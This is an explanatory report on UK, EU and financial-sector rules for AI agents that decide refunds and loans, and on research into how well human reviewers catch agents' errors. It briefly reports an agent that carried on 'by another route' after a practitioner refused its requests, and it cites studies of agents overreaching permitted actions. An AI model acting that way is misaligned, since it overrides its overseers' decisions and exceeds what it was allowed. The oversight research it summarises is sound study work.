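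The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The Information Commission (ICO) describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. For most personal data, a UK firm may now let software make significant decisions alone if the firm tells the customer about the decision and lets them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A UK retailer that also targets customers in Ireland must follow the EU rule for those customers.

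According to the ICO's *What is ADM*, part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, the UK rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated, meaning that no person is meaningfully involved. The firm then owes the customer the safeguards.

When the retailer's agent refuses a refund for a torn lining, it clearly makes a decision about a person, but it is harder to say whether that decision is significant. European data protection authorities treat the cancellation of a contract as having a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. An £80 refund is a much smaller matter, and the customer keeps a legal right to a remedy, which they could enforce in court. But few people go to court over £80, and some need the money to pay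 a bill.

Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a law firm's summary, quotes the ICO's draft as covering effects with "an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices". The draft also treats context as critical. The DRCF suggests that even an automated decision about a loyalty discount could be covered, depending on the circumstances. Because the retailer rarely knows which customers are short of money, and the safeguards cost little, it would be wise to treat every refusal of a refund as significant rather than argue about the threshold.

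### What counts as meaningful involvement

A person who clicks "approve" on everything isn't meaningfully involved. The DRCF advises firms to make sure that human involvement is not "tokenistic" and that the person can intervene in the agent's actions. In practice, the approver needs the facts of the case, enough knowledge to judge them and the authority to overrule the agent.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person also has to be involved in every decision before the firm applies it, and spot checks are not enough, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). If the retailer's staff review 200 of the day's 2,000 decisions that evening, all 2,000 are still solely automated, including the 200 they reviewed, because the firm had already applied them. So the regular review in the CMA's refund example cannot take a decision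 outside the rules on automated decisions.

Prior approval by a human can remove the need for the safeguards that apply to automated decisions, provided the approver reviews the case properly. Two minutes may be enough to check that a customer returned an unworn coat on day 14, but it is probably too short for a disputed fault, especially if the approver sees only the agent's summary and recommendation. A retailer whose approvers are hurried could pay for the staff and still owe customers those safeguards.

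In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation to refuse a claim might itself count as an automated decision if staff almost always follow it.

The DRCF's paper is stricter in one passage, which describes human supervision as necessary wherever an agent processes personal information and its decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects. For most personal data, that overstates what UK law requires since the 2025 Act, which lets a firm make the original decision without human involvement as long as the customer can get a person to intervene afterwards.

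The main exception is sensitive information, which the law calls special category data and still protects with stricter rules. It includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. A firm generally cannot base a significant, solely automated decision on such data without the person's explicit consent or a narrow ground of substantial public interest. Even in an ordinary refund chat, a customer might explain that they missed the 60-day limit because they were in hospital, and the agent would have to use that information to decide whether to waive the limit. Passing the case to staff is legally safer and kinder to the customer.

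### The customer's right to a person

The right to human intervention lets customers ask for a review of a decision made by software. The reviewer must be a person who can change the result, so sending the appeal to another AI model isn't enough. The agent also has to recognise the request in whatever words the customer uses, such as "this is ridiculous, can someone real look at it?" If the decision was significant and the request never reaches staff, the business may have broken data protection law. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations are responsible for how their agents use personal data, and the CMA takes a similar position on agents under consumer law.

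Appeals take less staff time than prior approval. If the agent refuses 200 customers a day and one in ten appeals to a person, staff spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on appeals, at ten minutes each. Approving all 200 refusals beforehand takes nearly 17 hours, at five minutes each. But appeals, like complaints, come only from customers who suspect a mistake, so a retailer that offers only appeals may comply with data protection law while breaching consumer law every day. Having staff approve doubtful refusals beforehand also covers customers who would not think to appeal.

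If a program confirms a plainly correct refusal without staff involvement, the decision is still solely automated. The refusal message should tell the customer that software made the decision, give the reason and explain how to reach a person.

### Where the ICO's guidance stands

Firms are still working from a draft of the ICO's updated guidance on automated decisions, on which the ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare this code, as Burges Salmon explain. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming and the code as future work. The code will matter more than ordinary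 guidance because the ICO will take it into account when enforcing the law.

On 8 October the ICO also opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document on six themes, from data security to who is accountable when an agent makes decisions about people. The document sets out how the ICO currently interprets the law for agents but creates no binding rules.

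In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence in the ICO's document. Eight concern transparency, including summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used. Five concern automated decisions, including one about how logs can help firms comply when a decision has several stages.

That request concerns a difficult problem for refund agents. Suppose the agent first classifies a photograph of a torn lining as ordinary wear and tear, then finds that the 60 days have passed, and recommends a refusal. A member of staff who sees only the last step will agree, because the refusal follows from the classification. But the classification was the decision that mattered, and nobody checked it. Until the ICO settles how it will treat such cases, the retailer should show its approvers the photograph and the customer's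 own words, and have them decide whether the item is faulty before they see the agent's recommendation.

### What firms do in practice

In the DSIT survey, 84% of businesses that had adopted AI said people checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). These figures cover every kind of AI, including software that drafts emails, and don't show whether the checks came before or after the firm acted on the output.

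There is less evidence about agents in particular. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68% of the agents they described took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. An agent can refuse a refund in fewer than ten steps, so a limit on the number of steps doesn't guarantee that a person sees the decision. The agent in the coat example needs about seven steps to handle the whole case.

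Few firms say their decisions are fully automated. The ICO's assessment cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handled digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. It also cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The figures are hard to compare because the Bank evidently counted systems in which people still played a part, while the legal definition covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement.

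The low 1% figure may also reflect how firms label their systems. The ICO notes that many call them "decision support" because a person is involved somewhere. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found employers using this label for recruitment tools even when nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. A retailer can check its own label by counting how often staff overrule the agent. If ten of the 200 daily refusals are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row contain no mistake is about 0.6% (0.95^100), so staff who approve 100 in a row without changing any are almost certainly missing mistakes.

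## Does human oversight catch the errors it is meant to catch?

People who check an AI agent's work miss many of its mistakes. In four experiments published in 2026, reviewers caught between 14% and 76% of the faults or unsafe actions. None of the four concerned customer service. One large field experiment at Alibaba did, but it didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught. Yet the CMA's advice to have someone "actively checking" an agent's decisions depends on that person recognising the wrong ones. Many organisations also depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another finding from *Measuring Agents in Production*, that 74% of 86 agent systems in live use relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

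### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, even when there is evidence against it. For example, a refund reviewer might approve an AI agent's refusal even though the customer's photograph shows bad stitching, or might not open the photograph because the agent flagged no problem.

Expertise reduces this bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. People also defer more to AI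 when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Refund staff are therefore more likely to accept an AI agent's mistake about a disputed fault than one about a missed deadline, which is easier to check.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average. Taking a majority vote among seven students made this worse, because voting amplifies the errors most people make. The exact figure is a poor guide to refunds, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues,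 2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff have the same weakness.

Human reviewers may miss errors partly because they get bored. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds drift more often when there is rarely anything to find. Attention also fades over time. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this finding to laboratory studies in 1948, in which people detected fewer brief signals the longer they kept watch.

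Clicking "approve" too often has a similar effect, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue and the DRCF calls consent fatigue. The data on it come from coding. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports that in Anthropic's research on how much autonomy people give agents, new users let the assistant act without asking roughly 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the assistant more often when something looks unusual.

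Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that the reviewer is careless. If ten of the retailer's 2,000 daily refund decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 1,990, or 99.5%.

Other reviewers lack the information or the authority to do the job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that nobody can reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone. For example, a refund reviewer who reads only the agent's final message cannot see that the agent relied on an outdated policy. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried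 on by another route. A refund reviewer who can object to a refusal but cannot issue the refund similarly lacks authority.

### What happened when researchers planted errors

Anthropic's test of approval fatigue had the most participants and the worst result. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

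Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. People guarding their own projects might be more careful, though they could also tire after dozens of requests in a day.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which reviewers had more time and a stronger reason to check. The researchers asked 36 Python programmers to complete six tasks each with a coding agent and to submit work that met every requirement. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only the basics. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They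 spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. Their confidence did not reliably indicate success, since they rated it four or five out of five in 79% of the failures.

Participants were more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers from a laboratory, but they suggest that a refund team may be alert the day after a scandal and much less alert a week later.

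Permission requests did somewhat better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to answer them approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do and stopped the rest, about 60%.

Records of real work show that reviewers became more lenient over time, but not whether they were wrong to do so. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they made on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers approved more of the agents' code out of habit,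 but they had no measure of its quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the agents had improved, approving more of their work was reasonable.

### The evidence from customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment involving 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. About half the workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple requests. They took over from it when necessary, while also dealing with harder requests themselves. The other workers handled all requests without the agent.

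The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision, and people took over 7,195 of them. A monitoring algorithm prompted about four-fifths of those takeovers, and supervisors initiated the rest on their own judgment.

Takeovers worked well when the agent had met a problem it could not solve. Ratings and repeat contacts were then about the same as in similar chats handled entirely by a person, although the chats took 19% longer. When the algorithm called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem was 6 percentage points higher. Workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in these chats. When supervisors stepped in early on their own initiative, ratings fell by 0.52 points, but repeat contacts became, if anything, less common.

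This is a reason for the retailer to transfer customers to staff the first time they ask. The result doesn't show how many wrong decisions a supervisor would notice, because Wang and colleagues measured ratings and repeat contacts, which don't reliably reveal a wrongful refusal. The agent also dates from 2024 and handled less than a tenth of the chats.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can fail and can also do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on public bodies' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

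Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. An organisation can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people often follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whose scores favoured release. Policies that require meaningful oversight rely on reviewers to understand the algorithm and not depend on it too heavily, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training.

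Green is also sceptical of letting people ask for a human review afterwards, the safeguard that UK data protection law now relies on for most automated decisions. The person harmed has to ask for the review, and may not know that they can.

The second objection is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a bad system look safe and lets the people who chose it blame whoever was supposed to be watching. Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that an algorithm that needs constant correction should be improved or abandoned. Green would also require a public body to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval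 before adopting it.

A shop could do the same on a smaller scale. It could launch an agent it knows is unreliable, on the grounds that "staff approve everything", and then discipline the employee who approved the 80th wrongful refusal of the week. The CMA's rule that a business is responsible for what its agent does stops the shop from shifting blame to anyone outside the business, but it doesn't protect the employee.

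### How far the objection reaches

Green says that much of the analysis also applies outside government, but refunds differ from many of these cases. A refund reviewer can look up whether the coat arrived 14 days ago, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will offend again. Checking the agent is therefore often easier than deciding from scratch, and the objection is strongest where the facts are in dispute.

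Human oversight does sometimes catch errors. A reply in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and Green cites a similar finding from Pennsylvania. According to the reply, oversight still often fails, and the EU's AI Act should require tests of it. This proposal is similar to Green's demand for evidence.

Another answer is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things a reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the right intentions. A tired employee with two minutes per case, no access to the order record and a bonus for speed lacks most of them. Green considers it an open question how much a better design could help, but doubts that it could remove the problem.

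A study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre provides some support for that doubt. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases whether the AI was fair or biased, so they often overruled it, but not because of the bias. A business that counts how often refund staff overrule its AI agent can therefore spot a reviewer who never objects, but it cannot tell from the count whether the objections are correct.

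*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the research consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, so both sides should be cautious. Even so, Green is right to put the burden of proof on the firm. If a firm offers human review as its reason for trusting an agent, it should be able to say how many errors the reviewers catch.

### What makes checking work better

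#### Fewer and better chosen cases

If staff check all 2,000 of a day's refund decisions, one in 200 of the decisions they check is wrong. If they check only the 100 refusals that a program cannot confirm, and all ten errors are among them, one in ten is wrong. The work of Epping and colleagues suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share of the errors, and Anthropic's work suggests that they would tire less.

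The amount of human review needed also depends on how well an agent can identify its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to predict. For the retailer, the difference would be about 190 cases a day.

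#### Planted errors

Airports already test their screeners this way, using software that projects a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. To see whether such tests improve detection, Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 images with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the task, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. Other remedies the paper reviews, including making people wait before answering, did not solve the problem.

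The benefit depended on the planted target resembling the real one. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, practice with one letter did little to help them find the other. The retailer would therefore need to plant several types of error, such as a torn lining on day 90, a worn coat returned on day 10 and a claim under the extended returns policy. Epping and colleagues ran a related experiment on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells, but the balance of their errors shifted towards false alarms.

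Planting errors also lets the retailer measure the catch rate, which it cannot learn from real cases alone. If it adds ten fake wrongful refusals a day to the 100 refusals that staff check, it will have 100 results after ten working days. If staff caught 70 of the fakes, the true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. The software must keep the fake cases away from customers.

#### Source documents beside the decision

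*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reviewer needs to see. Eighty volunteers approved or refused an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices.

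| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant log entries linked to a statement of the action's effect | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

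Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The gain from arranging them better is uncertain, because the statistical range runs from a 20-percentage-point fall in unsafe approvals to a four-point rise. Half of the actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious, and they would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a job where one decision in 200 is wrong. Suspicion also leads people to reject correct decisions. If refund staff rejected 14% of the agent's correct decisions, as users of the last display did, they would hold up about 280 a day.

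A clear summary of an agent's work can make people more confident in its wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to check answers from an agent that searches the web. Half the answers were wrong. A new display listed the requirements each answer had to meet, ticked them off and linked each one to the evidence. People found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. In an earlier round, people had often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

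*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy, and can otherwise increase it. The retailer should therefore show the reviewer the delivery date and current returns terms next to the photograph and the customer's words. A paragraph from the agent on why the refusal is correct is less useful, and a row of green ticks may be worse than no explanation.

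#### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people follow an AI's mistaken recommendations less often if they have to make their own decision first. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, but it normally takes up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save. For the retailer's 100 doubtful refusals it adds little time, because staff already need about five minutes for each and used to settle a whole request in six. When the employee and the agent disagree, a second employee can decide.

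#### Power to overrule

Reviewers have real authority only if the refund screen lets them pay the customer without a manager's signature. There is little evidence that this authority improves decisions by itself, and Green's judges had plenty of authority. Pay may also matter. On Taobao, Alibaba apparently paid workers for supervised chats by number alone, while their pay for other chats depended partly on quality. That gave them little reason to spend ten minutes calming an angry customer in a supervised chat. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they tested neither.

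### What still reaches the customer

Suppose the retailer's staff see all 2,000 decisions a day before they take effect, and catch 70% of the ten errors. Three wrong decisions would still reach customers each day, or nearly 1,100 a year. A 70% catch rate is optimistic, since only the two best displays in Hossain and colleagues' study approached or exceeded it. About six errors a day would get through at the 39% rate that Dissanayake and colleagues found, and nearly nine at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's test.

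Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of errors, both will miss 9% of them, or about one a day. If both believe the shop's 60-day limit also applies to faulty goods, the second will approve the same wrongful refusals as the first.

Improving the agent is more dependable, although reviewers may then catch a smaller share of its errors. If the retailer halves the agent's errors from ten a day to five and staff still catch 70%, 1.5 a day get through instead of 3. But rarer errors are easier to miss, and if the catch rate drops to 50%, 2.5 get through, only slightly fewer than before.

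A check is more useful if it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose a program that compares dates and amounts with the rules stops six of ten errors before staff see them. The remaining four are probably the difficult ones, so staff might catch only half. Two errors would then reach customers, compared with three if staff reviewed all ten and caught 70%.

For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists, treats human oversight as one layer of protection among several. A firm that relies on human review alone in effect accepts every error its reviewers miss, and it remains responsible to each customer affected. Before launch, it should plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, then estimate how many wrongly refused claims they would miss. If that number is too high, the firm should not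 let the agent refuse claims of that kind until it makes fewer mistakes.

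## How do the requirements differ between finance, the EU, the US and Singapore?

A retailer could use the same AI agent to handle refunds for customers in Manchester, Dublin, Los Angeles and Singapore, none of which requires staff to approve every refund. But suppose the retailer's checkout also offers loans of up to £1,000 from a separate lender, whose AI agent collects the applicant's income and spending details, decides whether to lend, and tells them the result. UK financial rules, EU law and US law all put specific duties on that lender, while Singapore relies more on guidance.

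UK financial regulation and US federal law mostly govern what happens to the customer, whether a person or a program dealt with them. The EU has similar consumer laws, but its AI Act adds duties that apply because the firm is using AI.

### The Consumer Duty and named managers in UK finance

The main extra demand on UK financial firms is the Consumer Duty, a set of binding FCA rules under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It took effect on 31 July 2023 for products on sale and on 31 July 2024 for older products. It applies to firms the FCA authorises, such as banks, insurers and lenders, so it covers the lender's agent but not the shop's refund agent. Since 15 July 2026 the FCA has also regulated the interest-free buy-now-pay-later loans that outside lenders provide at many shops' checkouts.

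The FCA says in its summary of how existing rules apply to AI that firms must design products that meet customers' needs and give fair value, give customers the information they need, and support them properly. General consumer law requires less, mainly that a business not mislead customers, pressure them or keep what it owes them. For example, an applicant might tell an AI loan agent that her employer has just cut her hours. If the agent answers all her questions truthfully and then lends her £1,000 based on last month's payslip, it has not misled her, but the lender may have breached both the Consumer Duty and the FCA's separate rule that it must reasonably assess whether she can afford the repayments.

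The Duty also requires a firm to check regularly what outcomes its customers get and whether some groups do worse than others, and its board must review the results at least once a year. If the firm finds that it has caused customers foreseeable harm, it must put this right, with compensation where appropriate, even for people who never complained. The CMA's guidance on refinement has no equivalent step, so a lender has a much clearer duty than a shop to look for customers its agent has already harmed.

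Financial firms must also be able to say which manager is responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other authorised firms since December 2019. It has no separate post for AI, so the manager in charge of an activity, such as lending, is generally responsible for any agent that carries it out. This partly addresses Green's concern that organisations blame the employee who was supposed to be watching.

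What counts as reasonable steps may change when software makes the decisions. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, as saying that agents bring new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace". A monthly report might be enough for a manager who runs a team of loan officers, but an agent could decide thousands of applications between reports.

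### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI. In January 2026 it launched the Mills Review, which examined AI in retail finance and made seven recommendations. *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime will stay as they are, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Banks also have guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority, whose policy on managing the risks of models is among the documents that the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as applying to AI.

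Firms told the FCA that they struggled to apply general rules to new uses of AI, and a committee of MPs recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The resulting guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October. It gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where it helps firms test their systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) that the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when a system fails).

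These examples are guidance and create no new duties, but they matter to lenders because they show what supervisors have already seen and disliked. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms.

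The FCA's concerns include "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A lender that buys its agent from a software company can lose track of how the agent works, and it may have no replacement ready if the supplier withdraws a model. The lender needs the same information as a shop that buys a refund agent, plus a way to keep taking applications while the agent is off.

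Opinions differ on how much the October document helps. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, calls the document a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". Bradley reads it as stressing controls where AI informs decisions with large financial consequences for customers. On that reading, controls would matter much more for a loan agent than for one that answers questions about opening hours. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

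Rundle has a point about managers, because a good example can show a lender what careful supervision looks like, but the head of lending needs to know how much checking would count as reasonable steps if the agent still went wrong. Neither the FCA nor the CMA has quantified this. When the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for agentic products, in November, it repeated that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

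### How much UK financial firms let agents do

The best figures on agents in any of these regimes come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

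| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |
| Communicate with customers automatically | 16%, or 34% with planned uses |

The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting their plans for the coming year. An agent that decides loans by itself would therefore be unusual in UK finance, though it is not unusual for a conventional scoring program to do so. The firms that answered may differ from the rest, and the regulators caution against applying the results to the whole sector.

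Of the 105 firms, 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. Some of the others may track customers' outcomes without treating this as monitoring of AI, which could satisfy the Consumer Duty. But writing a policy is the easiest part of what the CMA and the FCA ask for, and they also expect firms to check the live system.

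Third-party AI has also become more common. It made up 39% of all reported systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. About a third of respondents said that limited insight into external systems constrained their use. These figures help explain the FCA's warning about overreliance.

Firms that describe an agent's independence to the FCA should be careful with labels. The Mills Review and the DRCF both use five-level scales of autonomy, but the Mills Review names each level after the person's role. In HSF Kramer's summary, its lowest level is "human as operator", where AI only helps on demand, for example by summarising a product's terms. On the DRCF's scale, an operator is an agent that completes a job by itself, so a board that approves an "operator-level" loan agent could be approving either kind of system.

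### Why the EU treats refunds and credit scores differently

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It covers companies that supply AI systems in the EU, companies in the EU that use them, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU receive their systems' output. A Manchester retailer whose agent deals with customers in Dublin therefore has to follow it.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, most of which are used for purposes listed in Annex III. These include selecting job applicants, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness, but not customer service or refunds. According to the Act's preamble, a credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or an electricity contract, and a scoring system can repeat old patterns of discrimination. A wrongly refused £80 refund does less damage, and consumer law already covers it.

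A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that sorts payslips into folders for a loan officer might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to assess things such as their finances or behaviour. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so it cannot qualify. However, the Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the credit-scoring entry on the list.

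Because the class depends on what an agent is used for, a retailer can move an ordinary agent into it without changing the model. If the retailer lets its refund agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent is evaluating creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a firm that repurposes an ordinary system this way also takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before launch. A telephone agent that infers from a caller's voice that they are angry also falls into the class, because emotion recognition is on the list. Inferring anger from the text of a chat does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition covers only biometric data such as a voice or face.

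### Human oversight and monitoring under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act does not require anyone to approve each loan. The requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to certain biometric identification systems.

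Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The evidence on reviewers suggests that awareness won't be enough. A lender could meet the article's wording with a stop button, a clear screen and a training course while its staff still approved most of the agent's mistakes, and it would have to test the staff to find out.

Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, here the lender. It must:

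- follow the provider's instructions and make sure that any data it controls suits the purpose;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority";
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk to people's health, safety or rights;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period;
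- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

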